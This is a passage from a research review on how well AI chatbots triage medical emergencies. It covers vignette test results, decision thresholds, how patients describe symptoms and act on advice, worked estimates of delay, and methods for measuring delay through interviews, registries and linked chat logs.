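Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) got better results from a larger test in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*. In late March 2026, they tested the chatbots on 112 vignettes with four levels of urgency. The chatbots under-triaged emergencies in 23 of 415 responses (5.5%, confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%), each time recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately.

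In 97% of their 786 errors, the chatbots recommended more urgent care than the patient needed. They were least accurate when the patient needed an assessment within a week, choosing the right level of urgency only 20% of the time. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies also tended to over-triage more.

This test also made the chatbots choose one of four urgency levels after a single message, so that format alone doesn't cause a 50% failure rate. When the researchers asked for a one-sentence recommendation instead, the chatbots still caught 96% of emergencies. But the cases may have been easier, because a language model wrote them with enough detail to support the intended urgency. The typical message was 564 words long, while someone in a crisis, or a frightened relative, may write only a line or two.

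Disagreement among the clinicians also limits what these scores mean. Fifty clinicians rated the vignettes, and two clinicians rating the same vignette chose the same level only 63% of the time. Their kappa was 0.50, compared with 0.90 for the three physicians at Mount Sinai. Some apparent over-triage could therefore be a difference of opinion, especially at the middle levels, where clinicians agreed least.

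### Newer models and the threshold for urgent advice

A chatbot that gives the wrong advice may have misjudged how likely an emergency is. It may also have judged the risk correctly but set too high a threshold for sending someone to hospital. In decision theory, the right threshold depends on the cost of each error:

threshold = cost of an unnecessary referral ÷ (cost of an unnecessary referral + cost of a missed emergency)

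If missing an emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary trip, the chatbot should advise urgent care for anyone whose chance of an emergency is above about 9% (1 ÷ 11). If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to the Mount Sinai vignettes. The team, from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, asked each model for the probability of an emergency and, in a separate conversation, for a recommendation. Without special instructions, GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies, but they also sent 12% to 28% of the other patients to an emergency department. ChatGPT Health had caught 48% of the emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients.

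All these models ranked the cases well. Given a randomly chosen emergency and a randomly chosen non-emergency, they gave the emergency the higher probability at least 95% of the time. The team also tested GPT-5-mini, the small model that reportedly ran ChatGPT Health in January. An instruction that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary referral raised the share of emergencies caught by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals.

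Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of ChatGPT Health's under-triage came from its threshold rather than from a lack of medical knowledge. The threshold can't explain all of it, because ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's own probabilities would have allowed at the same rate of unnecessary referrals. The January version is no longer publicly accessible, so nobody can retest it to settle the matter. The 94% to 100% figure comes from the same asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes, so it is not evidence that newer models catch nearly all emergencies.

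A low threshold for recommending urgent care causes many false alarms because most people with symptoms don't have an emergency. If 20 of every 1,000 people who ask about symptoms have one, a chatbot that catches 95% of emergencies and wrongly refers 20% of everyone else would refer 19 people who need urgent care and 196 who don't. Fewer than one in ten of its referrals would be correct.

If chatbots reported lower confidence when they were wrong, a low score could trigger a question or a human review. But ChatGPT Health's stated confidence did not predict whether its advice on a given case was correct, and in the psychiatric test, the chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 of their missed emergencies. *ELICITED* (2026), a test based on hospital records, had a more promising result: GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 reported lower confidence when they made severe errors. A severe error meant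 assigning one of the two lowest of five urgency levels to a patient whom the hospital had placed in one of the two highest.

OpenAI has also changed its products since January. In June, its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) described GPT-5.5 Instant as better at recognizing when someone may need urgent care and at asking for context. *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that a health feature was being released to American users in July. A test score therefore applies only to the model tested and the date of the test.

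| Model or product | Date | Test | Emergencies or urgent cases under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | January 2026 | Ramaswamy and colleagues, asthma and ketoacidosis | 51.6% |
| ChatGPT Health | January 2026 | Ramaswamy and colleagues, four textbook emergencies | 0% |
| 15 chatbots, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | Weilnhammer and colleagues, psychiatric emergencies | 5.5% |
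| GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | Fraile Navarro and colleagues, asthma and ketoacidosis | 17% to 50%, depending on format |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | Hua and colleagues, urgent cases | 15.7%, or 9.8% with a short instruction |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2026 | Hua and colleagues, urgent cases | 19.6%, or 13.7% with a short instruction |
| GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Published July 2026 | Yamin and colleagues, asthma and ketoacidosis | 0% to 6% |

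### Symptom checkers and laypeople

An imperfect chatbot can still be useful, so its scores should be compared with those of whatever people would otherwise use. In 2015, Hannah Semigran and colleagues tested 23 symptom checkers on 45 vignettes. The programs gave appropriate triage advice 57% of the time overall and 80% of the time in emergencies.

Marvin Kopka and colleagues (2025) reviewed 19 studies of whether people, symptom checkers and language models choose the right level of care. Accuracy ranged from 47% to 62% for laypeople, from 58% to 76% for language models and from 12% to 90% for symptom checkers. The language models, which are now well out of date, seem to have had a modest advantage over laypeople. But the studies used different cases and scales, which can change a score as much as the choice of tool does. Participants in Levine and Mehrotra's web search experiment scored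 about 74%, well above the review's range for laypeople.

In England, the natural comparison for a chatbot is NHS 111 online, the web version of the telephone line. Users answer set questions and get a recommended type of care, often with a time limit of a few hours, so the recommendations can include the same-day advice that the Mount Sinai scale lacks. A vignette test can easily be unfair to either system. A vignette that contains every relevant fact favours the chatbot, because it supplies information that a real user might never have typed but that the set questions of NHS 111 online would have elicited. If the vignette is brief, whoever enters it into NHS 111 online has to invent answers to many of the questions.

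A better comparison would give both tools the same patient and let each ask its own questions. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) comes closer to this by having a language model play the patient in 40 cases while a triage tool asks follow-up questions. This simulated patient can withhold a fact until the tool asks for it, but it is probably more cooperative than some real patients, such as a man with chest pain who has already decided he has heartburn.

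### From urgency to delay

Vignettes are good for finding faults before users encounter them. If a chatbot tells an asthma patient to wait two days because he can still speak in full sentences, its developer can change the chatbot and run the same case again. Vignettes can also isolate the effect of a single remark, which would be very hard with real patients. But they don't measure how long people take to seek care, and the effect of the advice on delay depends on what people would have done without it.

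Whether a chatbot reduces delay depends on how many users would have waited without it, as well as on how often its advice is urgent enough. Suppose its advice is urgent enough in 90% of emergencies and everyone follows it. Of every 100 users with an emergency, 90 would seek care at once and 10 would wait. The chatbot would cut the number who wait from 40 to 10 if 40 of the 100 would have waited without it, but would raise it from 5 to 10 if only 5 would have.

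The mix of symptoms matters for the same reason. A chatbot can help most when symptoms are vague or still developing, and tests built from textbook emergencies include few such cases. The calculation also assumes that users describe their symptoms as fully as a vignette does and then follow the chatbot's advice, and a vignette test can't check either assumption.

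## Testing what people do with the advice

To benefit from a chatbot, a man with chest tightness has to describe the symptom, read the answer, decide what to do and do it. Researchers have mostly studied these steps separately, in volunteers and ordinary users who rarely had an emergency.

### What people leave out

People seem to write less for a chatbot than for a doctor. In an experiment described in the University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026), 500 people wrote reports of unusual headaches and flu-like symptoms. Some believed a doctor would read their reports, and others believed a chatbot would. Reports meant for a chatbot were less suitable for judging urgency and averaged 229 characters, compared with 256 for those meant for a doctor. The difference in quality also appeared among participants who had the symptoms at the time.

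The missing 27 characters are about as long as "and it began on the stairs." The researchers argue that such a gap can lead a chatbot to give wrong advice. That is plausible, but it depends on which words are missing.

One suspected reason people withhold details from chatbots is that they don't expect a machine to understand what is particular about their case. Ramesh, Daneshzand and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents*, also found more ordinary reasons. They asked 15 people to think aloud while using a chatbot for imagined problems such as migraine and insomnia. Nine had trouble knowing how to begin or what to include, and 11 struggled to put a bodily feeling into words. Five wanted to test the chatbot before telling it much, for example by asking what migraines are. Four avoided personal details altogether and asked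 general questions, such as what commonly causes stomach pain. In an emergency, a trial question wastes a minute or so, but a general question could waste much more because the answer won't take into account that the person in pain is, say, a man in his sixties who smokes.

People also can't volunteer a detail if they don't know it matters. A man who believes he has heartburn, for example, may not think to mention that it comes on when he climbs stairs. In *Influences on trust in the use of AI-based triage*, patients and staff in Sweden raised this problem about an automated triage chat, and one staff member added that patients may not properly answer questions that seem irrelevant to them.

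Users also skip parts of the reply. Of the 15 people Ramesh and colleagues observed, five focused on bold headings or highlighted phrases and four jumped to the closing summary. Three scanned for words such as "doctor" or "blood test," which they took as cues to act. Most of these readers could easily miss advice to call an ambulance if it came in the middle of a long paragraph.

### Chatbots that ask questions back

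When a description is incomplete, a chatbot can ask for what is missing, as doctors do. In *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, doctors' first replies to patients' written questions were often a series of questions. The chatbots mostly listed possible explanations, from most to least likely, and occasionally asked a question in between.

In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), Sayres, Hao and colleagues at Google tested whether people want to be questioned. They compared the ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which asked nothing in 90% of its first replies, with a version they had trained to ask for details, which asked a specific clarifying question in 88%. 130 people tried both versions, in random order, on a health question of their own. Participants found the modified version more helpful and better tailored to their situation,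 but had no clear preference about which they would use next time.

Whether people answered the chatbot's questions depended heavily on where it put them. In an earlier round of the same research, the questions came in the middle or at the end of long answers, and only one of ten participants answered them directly. Another thought they were rhetorical. The team later moved the answer to a separate column, leaving only the questions in the main conversation, and people began to reply to them again. ChatGPT's long answer about dizziness in May 2026 had its questions at the very end, so it would probably have had the same problem.

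Hua and colleagues suggest that the best reply to a vague complaint such as dizziness may be a few targeted questions and a brief safety warning. If the person then reports weakness on one side of the body, the chatbot should send them to emergency care at once. If they had only skipped a meal and soon felt better, self-care advice might be enough.

The largest test so far of having a chatbot ask follow-up questions measured diagnostic accuracy. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, and the other four asked follow-up questions. Accuracy, defined as listing the right diagnosis among five possibilities, was about 28% higher on average in the versions that asked questions. It did not differ significantly between versions that followed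 a doctor's standard list of questions and those that chose their own. The team could check accuracy only for the 1,228 people who reported a diagnosis from a clinician, some of whom may have misremembered it.

A more accurate list of diagnoses could bring someone to care sooner, because a serious cause is more likely to be on it. But Breda and colleagues did not test when people sought care. In an emergency, each question also takes time and gives the user another chance to give up. About 40,000 people enrolled in the Fitbit study and only a third completed a conversation, though some of the others may never have started one. When symptoms suggest a heart attack, a chatbot should therefore ask about the most dangerous signs first and stop as soon as an answer is enough to decide whether the user needs emergency care.

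### How advice changes a person's judgment

Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, tested whether reading a chatbot's advice leads people to a better decision. In March 2024, 600 people in Germany without professional medical training each read one of 27 case descriptions, written by real patients while they were deciding whether to seek care. The participants imagined that they or someone close to them had the symptoms and chose between emergency care, contacting a doctor and self-care. Each participant then saw advice about the case from a randomly assigned tool, either ChatGPT or Ada, the symptom checker in the Berlin trial, and chose again.

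| Correct choices | Before Ada | After Ada | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 53.2% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Emergencies | 63.6% | 81.8% | 68.2% | 90.9% |
| Cases for a doctor | 82.8% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| Self-care cases | 13.1% | 36.9% | 16.3% | 8.1% |

Ada improved people's choices overall and ChatGPT did not, but the overall figures are a poor guide to delay in emergencies. Most of Ada's gain came from people who had wanted to see a doctor about a minor problem and then decided to look after it themselves. ChatGPT made people more cautious. Fewer recognized a self-care case and more recognized an emergency, so the two changes roughly canceled out.

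The rise from 68.2% to 90.9% is the most encouraging result here for anyone who hopes chatbots shorten delay, but it comes from very few people. Judging from the percentages, only 22 participants in each group had an emergency to assess, probably from just two of the 27 cases. In the ChatGPT group, 15 of the 22 were right before the advice and 20 were right after it. Even if five people switched to the right answer and nobody switched away from it, chance alone would produce a result that one-sided about 6% of the time. Kopka and colleagues report a p value of 0.13 after adjusting for multiple comparisons, so ChatGPT may have helped a good deal in emergencies or hardly at all.

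The trial also made things easier for the chatbot than real life would. Participants only read a finished answer. The researchers had given ChatGPT the whole case and asked how urgent it was, so participants couldn't leave out a symptom or ask only about a remedy such as antacids. No group chose twice without seeing advice, so some of the changes may have come from people reconsidering. Participants were about 31 on average and spent around four minutes on the task. Their middle option, contacting a doctor, could mean a phone call that afternoon or an appointment in three weeks, so even a correct choice is weak evidence of how soon someone would get care. The trial used the March 2024 version of ChatGPT, which is now long out of date.

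In the ChatGPT group, 14 of the 36 people who had chosen correctly and then saw incorrect advice switched to follow it. Most of the 14 probably switched to more care than they needed, since 39 of the 50 people who changed their minds after reading ChatGPT's advice moved toward more urgent care. The trial therefore gives little evidence of how often someone ready to call an ambulance would decide against it after reading that the problem can wait. The paper's figures for people who first chose incorrectly and then saw correct advice are unusable because they are inconsistent. For ChatGPT, it reports 38 of 52 people as 57%, but the correct figure is 73%.

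The same team interviewed 24 other people who used one of the tools themselves. People who felt sure about a case said they would decide on their own, without looking anything up. If that holds for real symptoms, the men who are most certain that they have heartburn will seldom consult a chatbot. Participants also trusted answers less when they sounded generic. Some chose more urgent care because the answer had confused them. One had been fairly sure that the problem wasn't urgent until ChatGPT listed the worst possibilities first. An answer can therefore lead someone to choose more urgent care without convincing them of any explanation, which the common-sense model doesn't obviously predict.

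Accurate advice can also fail because it goes against what people are used to. Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026), in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, showed 100 adults in Bangalore pairs of chatbot conversations about a cold, a child's diarrhea and a tension headache. One chatbot in each pair followed medical guidelines. The other prescribed what local doctors often give, such as antibiotics for the cold, and most participants preferred it. When the researchers added a short explanation to the guideline advice, for example that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and not colds, preferences among another 100 people shifted toward it. These choices were about treating minor illness, but researchers could easily run the same test on emergency advice by adding one sentence on why an ambulance is better than the family car.

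### What users say they will do

In *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026) analyzed a much larger sample, 116,890 completed sessions on the free web symptom checker Symptomate. From January to August 2025, its English-language visitors could choose between a questionnaire with set answers and a conversation in which they typed freely. Both used the same statistical engine to select questions and recommend a level of care. In the conversation, a language model turned the user's words into terms the engine could use. Questionnaires made up 86% of the completed sessions.

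The median session lasted 8 minutes 21 seconds by conversation and 4 minutes 25 seconds by questionnaire. About a minute and a half of the difference was extra time spent waiting for the chatbot's messages to appear. The conversation also gathered a median of 36 symptoms and risk factors, compared with 32 for the questionnaire. Four extra minutes hardly matter to someone who would otherwise have waited all evening, but they only delay help for someone who was about to call an ambulance.

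After the recommendation, users could fill in a short survey about what they planned to do. It measured only intended adherence, meaning whether users said they would follow the advice.

| Recommended care | Intended adherence after conversation | Intended adherence after questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Self-care | 85.4% | 61.9% |
| Routine consultation | 28.5% | 32.3% |
| Consultation within 24 hours | 30.6% | 33.1% |
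| Emergency room | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| Ambulance | 11.5% | 4.9% |

Among people told to go to an emergency room, those who had talked with the AI were more than twice as likely to say they would go. Marecka and colleagues suggest that this effect could shorten delays for high-risk patients if later studies confirm it.

The conversation may not have caused the difference. Users picked the format themselves, and someone worried enough to spend eight minutes typing may also be readier to go to hospital. The researchers adjusted for age and sex but could not adjust for worry, which they had not measured. Also, 31.2% of conversation users filled in the survey, compared with 5.9% of questionnaire users. The 10.5% therefore reflects the plans of a small minority, who may have been unusually dissatisfied or unusually conscientious.

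Many users also left before they got any advice. Only 54% of those who started a conversation finished it, compared with 73% for the questionnaire. If people heading for an emergency-room recommendation dropped out at these average rates, and the survey respondents were typical of those who finished, about 13 of every 100 such people who started a conversation would finish it and plan to go, compared with about 8 for the questionnaire. The conversation's advantage would shrink from a factor of 2.3 to 1.7.

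The two formats may not have given the same advice for the same symptoms. In internal checks, the language model's translation of users' words had a precision of 73%, and no clinician reviewed the individual sessions. If the conversational format made fewer mistaken referrals to the emergency room, its users would have had better reason to agree with its advice. The study comes from Infermedica, which makes Symptomate and would like to sell conversational triage. Marecka and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses, but removing them would take an independent trial with random assignment.

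Both figures are low, whatever the explanation for the gap. About three in four conversation users who were told to go to an emergency room did not say they would. Some surely had nothing urgent and were right to doubt the advice, and a few may have been trying out the website with invented symptoms.

Other surveys got much higher figures, largely because they asked different questions. In *Health Information Seeking From an Intelligent Web-Based Symptom Checker*, 76% of the Buoy users who answered said they intended to follow its recommendations, but many of them may have already planned to do what it recommended. Whether people would follow advice that differed from their original plan bears more directly on delay, and only 27.9% of respondents in *A multinational survey of patient utilization* said they would.

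Advice is especially unlikely to change the plans of people who have already decided what to do. In *Patients’ Utilization and Perception of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Symptom Assessment*, 86% of 494 people in a British doctor's waiting room said that using Ada had not changed their decision about what to do next. Only six people switched from seeing the doctor to going to an emergency department.

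### From intention to action

People can know the right action and still not intend to take it. In *Public awareness of early symptoms of acute coronary syndrome*, a survey in Palestine, 90.1% of respondents knew to call an ambulance immediately for a heart attack, but only 56.2% said they would call one for chest pain lasting more than five minutes. Another 23.1% would go by private car, which might not take any longer, but 15.3% would wait to see whether they felt better.

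Far fewer studies have followed people to see what they did. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a scoping review, found that research on symptom assessment and self-triage largely measures intentions. In the diary study *More than Decision Support* (2026), for example, one participant asked two chatbots about her symptoms. Both stressed that the problem was serious and told her to have her ear examined, and she promptly went. A single case can't show how many people read the same advice and stayed at home.

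There is a little more evidence for older tools. *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*, a systematic review, describes a Dutch web triage system that asked 192 patients about their intentions. Only 35 of them answered a later survey, and 20 of those (57%) said they had followed the advice. People who had intended to follow it were more likely to report doing so, so intentions are somewhat informative. But more than four in five patients didn't answer the later survey, so the 57% could be far off.

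The same review reports on the NHS's tests of online triage in England. Users generally planned to do what the tool advised, except when it told them to call an ambulance or go to an emergency department. Those users tended to say they would see a general practitioner instead or, in one region, look after themselves. *A scoping review on the use and usefulness of online symptom checkers* gives a likely reason: people often found the urgent advice inappropriate because the programs were so cautious.

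The best records of actual behavior come from the NHS 111 telephone line. *To what extent do callers follow the advice given* linked calls to callers' later use of health services. Of 137,897 callers who were told to go to an emergency department, 42% went. Another 15% contacted an out-of-hours general practitioner, and 34% used no service at all. When the advice was self-care, 83% sought no further help. In about two-thirds of cases, the records did not include the advice given, so these rates may not hold for all callers.

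When NHS 111 sent an ambulance, 69% of callers had a recorded ambulance response and 10% had no recorded use of any service. These callers were presumably sicker than those told to make their own way, which would explain some of the difference. But the call handler had also decided for them, while someone using a chatbot that can only recommend calling an ambulance still has to make the call.

NHS 111 callers went to the emergency department at nearly twice the rate at which Symptomate's conversation users said they would. That doesn't mean people do more than they intend, because people who phone a helpline and speak to someone differ from visitors to a free website, and may well be sicker. Intentions measured with one tool are therefore an unreliable basis for predicting behavior with another. The NHS 111 figures also measure whether callers followed the advice rather than how long they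 delayed seeking care.

### A worked estimate for 100 people

No study follows people with emergencies from a chatbot's answer to the moment they set out for care. A rough calculation can still show which of these numbers matter most. It covers only decision time and assumes that the journey takes equally long for everyone. Several of its inputs are guesses, and the rest come from studies that measured something slightly different, so the results illustrate how delay varies but do not forecast it.

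| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People who would go at once without a chatbot | 68 of 100 | Share who recognized an emergency before seeing ChatGPT's advice in the trial by Kopka and colleagues |
| How long the other 32 would wait | 5 hours | Invented |
| Length of the chat | 8 minutes | Median conversation on Symptomate |
| People who go at once after good advice | 91 of 100 | Share who recognized an emergency after seeing ChatGPT's advice |
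| People wrongly told they can wait 24 hours | Half | ChatGPT Health's results for asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis |
| People ready to go who obey that wrong advice | Half | A guess, somewhat above the 14 of 36 who gave way to wrong advice |
| People inclined to wait who go when told to | 24% | Intended adherence to emergency-room advice after a Symptomate conversation |
| People inclined to wait who are told they can | Still wait 5 hours | Invented |

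Without a chatbot, 68 people go at once and 32 wait 300 minutes, so the mean delay is 0.32 × 300, or 96 minutes. The median delay is zero because more than half go at once.

In an optimistic scenario, 100 people each spend 8 minutes on a chat, then 91 seek urgent care immediately and 9 still wait five hours. The mean delay falls to 8 + 0.09 × 300, or 35 minutes. This assumes that everyone who recognizes the emergency acts on it, which the intention surveys give good reason to doubt.

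In a pessimistic version, the chatbot wrongly tells half of the 100 people that they can wait 24 hours, in line with the 52% of emergency responses that were not urgent enough in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Of the 68 people who were ready to go, 34 get this advice and 17 follow it, so 51 leave after the chat. Of the 32 who were inclined to wait, the chatbot tells 16 to go, and about 4 do. The other 28 wait five hours as before. The mean delay is then about 337 minutes, made up of 8 for the chat, 245 for the 17 people who wait a day, and 84 for the 28 who wait five hours.

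| | Mean | Median | Gone within an hour | Still at home after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 96 min | 0 min | 68 | 0 |
| Good advice, mostly followed | 35 min | 8 min | 91 | 0 |
| Half told they can wait | 337 min | 8 min | 55 | 17 |

The mean wait more than triples in the gloomy version, but the median rises by only 8 minutes in both the gloomy and hopeful versions because more than half of the people still leave as soon as the chat ends. If a study reported only the median, readers could not distinguish a chatbot that cut the mean wait by an hour from one that kept 17 in 100 people at home for a day.

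The pessimistic result depends heavily on the assumed 24-hour wait. If the 17 misled people gave up waiting after five hours, perhaps because the pain got worse, the mean would be 143 minutes. The result also assumes that people who were ready to go and people who weren't are equally likely to get wrong advice. But the same vague symptoms probably mislead both the chatbot and the patient. If all 32 people who were inclined to wait got wrong advice, along with 18 of the others, the mean would be about 234 minutes. Both means are still well above 96 minutes.

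Wrong advice does so much damage because it can delay a person who was ready to go by a whole day, while right advice saves a hesitant person five hours at most. If only 24% of hesitant people were persuaded to go, a chatbot that never made a mistake would lower the mean delay from 96 to about 81 minutes. Telling 3% of people with emergencies to wait would cancel that gain. If every hesitant person followed the chatbot's advice to go, it could be wrong about 15% of the time before the mean rose above 96 minutes.

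The mean delay can also mislead. For clot-dissolving stroke drugs, a 24-hour wait is little worse than a five-hour one, because both miss the 4.5-hour window. The number of people who leave early enough for treatment matters more in that case. It falls from 68 to 55 in the pessimistic version, which is a serious loss but much less dramatic than the change in the mean.

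## Measuring delay by observing patients

To find out whether a chatbot changes when people reach a hospital, researchers have to study people who had a real emergency. They can interview patients in the emergency department, add a question about chatbots to a heart attack or stroke registry, or ask patients for their chats and link the chats to hospital records. Patients in these studies, unlike those in a randomized trial, choose for themselves whether to ask a chatbot, so users and non-users may differ in other ways that affect how long they wait.

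### Defining the time points

Researchers first have to decide which moments to record. The best-known guidance comes from cancer research. In *The Aarhus statement*, Weller, Vedsted and colleagues (2012) found little consistency in how studies defined and measured the steps before a diagnosis. They define the starting point as when a person first notices a bodily change or symptom. Because this can mean at least four different moments, they ask researchers to report which one they used. For the man with chest tightness in the earlier example, the choice changes the measured delay by almost four hours.

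| Possible starting point | When it happens for him | Delay until he arrives at 23:25 |
|---|---|---|
| He notices a bodily change | 18:30, tightness on the stairs | 4 h 55 min |
| He treats it as a symptom | 20:00, when he takes an antacid | 3 h 25 min |
| He has an alarm symptom | 18:30 to a doctor, 22:15 to him | 4 h 55 min or 1 h 10 min |
| He sees a reason to contact a professional | 22:15, pain in his arm | 1 h 10 min |

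A study that started the clock at 22:15 would miss the hours in which a chatbot could have helped or harmed him most.

The Aarhus statement also defines the first presentation as the point at which the clinician seeing the patient could have begun an investigation or a referral. A chatbot can do neither, so researchers should record a chat as an event during the wait.

Cancer studies measure delay in days, but studies of emergencies need clock times. *Influencing factors of patient delay for decision-making in older patients* aimed for a precision of 15 minutes. If a patient placed the onset between 14:00 and 14:30, the study recorded 14:15 and checked it with relatives and ambulance records where possible.

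Better wording can only partly solve the problem. In *The Aarhus statement on cancer diagnostic research*, Coxon, Campbell and colleagues (2018) tried out questions based on the statement with 43 patients, 25 of whom had cancer, and ten doctors and researchers. The phrase "bodily change" confused some participants, and the questions were hardest to answer when symptoms were vague or there were several. Coxon and colleagues advise researchers to consider using two or more sources of data. In a study of chatbots, the saved chat is an unusually good second source.

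### Interviews in the emergency department

An interview study needs trained staff, the hospital's record of arrival and, ideally, the patient's phone. *The MEDEA FAR-EAST Study* (Hoschar, Pan and colleagues, 2019) describes interviews with heart attack patients in four Shanghai hospitals. Interviewers asked roughly when symptoms began, then narrowed down the time by relating it to meals, sleep and other routines. They asked separately when the patient had decided to seek help, and took the arrival time from the registration receipt. They measured the delay for 294 of the 296 eligible patients.

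The Shanghai interviewers dated onset from when symptoms worsened or became continuous. That is reasonable for timing a heart attack, but it would leave out a chat about an earlier twinge. A chatbot study should record both when symptoms first appeared and when they worsened or became continuous.

The core of the interview could be the seven items below.

| Item | Question | What to check it against |
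|---|---|---|
| Onset | When did you first notice anything unusual? Did it go away, and when did it come back to stay? | Daily routines, relatives |
| First suspicion | When did you first think it might be serious? What did you think it was before that? | Relatives, messages sent at the time |
| Each conversation | Whom or what did you ask about it before getting help? Please include relatives, phone lines, websites and chatbots. When did each conversation start and end? | Call list and chat history |
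| Advice recalled | What did they tell you to do, and how soon? What were you planning to do before you asked? | The saved chat |
| Decision | When did you decide to get professional help, and who made the decision? | Whoever was there |
| Call | When did you, or someone else, call for help or set off? | Call list, ambulance record |
| Arrival | None, unless the record is missing | Hospital registration |

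Interviewers should write down the earliest and latest plausible time for each event. Before the patient looks at his phone, they should ask what advice he remembers, so that they can compare his account with what the chatbot wrote. Asking everyone about all sources of advice avoids singling out the chatbot as a suspected cause of delay.

It helps to recruit patients early. Eddelien, Butt and colleagues (2021), in *Patient‐reported factors associated with early arrival for stroke treatment*, had assistants approach Danish patients with suspected stroke soon after admission, before doctors had confirmed the diagnosis. Based on the final workup, they later excluded 124 of the 603 people who had agreed to take part. A chatbot study should keep such patients so that it can measure how often people come in with a false alarm.

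Interviews miss many people. The Danish team did not have time to approach 244 patients. Bystanders helped with 86 of the final 479 interviews and answered in place of the patient in another 23, which let the team include some people who could not speak. The Shanghai study excluded anyone whose heart had stopped before they reached the hospital and patients with cognitive impairment or a language barrier.

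Oslislo, Witt and colleagues (2026) surveyed 9,719 patients in *Comparing emergency medical service and walk-in patients in German emergency departments*. They surveyed patients only between 10 a.m. and 10 p.m. and excluded those in immediate danger. People ask Copilot more personal questions about symptoms in the evening and at night, so a daytime study could miss many of the patients who had asked a chatbot. Interviewing overnight arrivals the next morning would include some of them.

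In Shanghai, the interview and questionnaires took one to two hours of staff time per patient, or roughly 750 hours for 500 patients. Much of that time was spent on psychological questionnaires that a chatbot study could drop. Patients give up little privacy if they keep their phones and read out only the times and the main advice.

### A question in a registry

Registries collect standard information about every patient with a given diagnosis at participating hospitals. A registry could add the question "Before getting help, did you or anyone with you ask a chatbot about these symptoms?", with the answers "yes," "no" and "not asked," and a space for the time of the first message. If 5% of patients had asked a chatbot, a registry of 50,000 would include 2,500 users, while an interview study of 500 would include 25.

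The main weakness of this method is that the time of onset is often missing, particularly for stroke. *A retrospective cohort study of stroke onset* reports that it was missing for 58% of 56,969 cases in an American registry between 2005 and 2007. Sometimes the patient can't say when symptoms began, and sometimes busy staff don't write it down. In *Inter-rater reliability of data elements*, which tested a prototype of the same registry, two people each reviewed the same 104 records, and both found a specific onset time in only 19.

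German researchers also lacked an exact onset time for 53% of the patients in *Diurnal Variation of Intravenous Thrombolysis Rates for Acute Ischemic Stroke*. They estimated a range from when the patient was last seen well, such as 6 to 24 hours before admission, and picked a random time within it. This may be good enough for comparing day with night, but it can't show whether a patient used an AI chat one hour or ten hours after symptoms began.

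Registries also tend to lack the departure times of patients who came by car. Researchers can ask patients afterward what happened before admission, as Nilsson and colleagues did in a questionnaire mailed three to six months after the heart attack. This method is cheap, but it reaches only survivors and relies on memories that are months old.

The extra question takes seconds and reveals little beyond what the registry already holds, but every hospital has to agree to ask it. Staff must ask every patient, because if nurses mainly ask those who arrive late, the registry will contain too many slow users and too few fast ones. Researchers could detect this by checking whether "not asked" is more common among patients who came early. Since a registry usually covers only confirmed cases, it leaves out people whom a chatbot sent to hospital unnecessarily.

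### Chat logs linked to hospital records

A chat log records the exact words and time of each message, so researchers don't have to rely on memory for either. They still need the hospital record to know when the patient arrived and an interview to know when the symptoms began, which the user may never mention in the chat.

Two studies of Google searches suggest how many patients would take part. Asch, Asch and colleagues recruited patients at an American hospital for *Google search histories of patients presenting to an emergency department*. Barcroft, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024) recruited women whose doctors had referred them to a London hospital for *Using online search activity for earlier detection of gynaecological malignancy*.

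| | Asch and colleagues | Barcroft and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Approached | 703 | 844 |
| Had a Google account | 334 of the 411 willing to join a study | 652 |
| Agreed to share their searches | 165 | 392 |
| Final sample | 103 (15% of those approached) | 235 (28%) |

In the American study, 46 people had searched for something related to their complaint in the week before the visit. At that rate, researchers would have to approach 1,000 patients to find about 65 with a relevant search, and probably more to find 65 with a relevant chat. The participants were younger than the department's other patients, and more of them were women. Their files left out searches made while signed out or on another person's phone. A patient's chat records would similarly leave out a chat his wife had on her own phone.

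*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) used the full ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who downloaded them with OpenAI's export feature. The histories included 15,555 conversations about health, but the study had no hospital records, so it could not measure delay.

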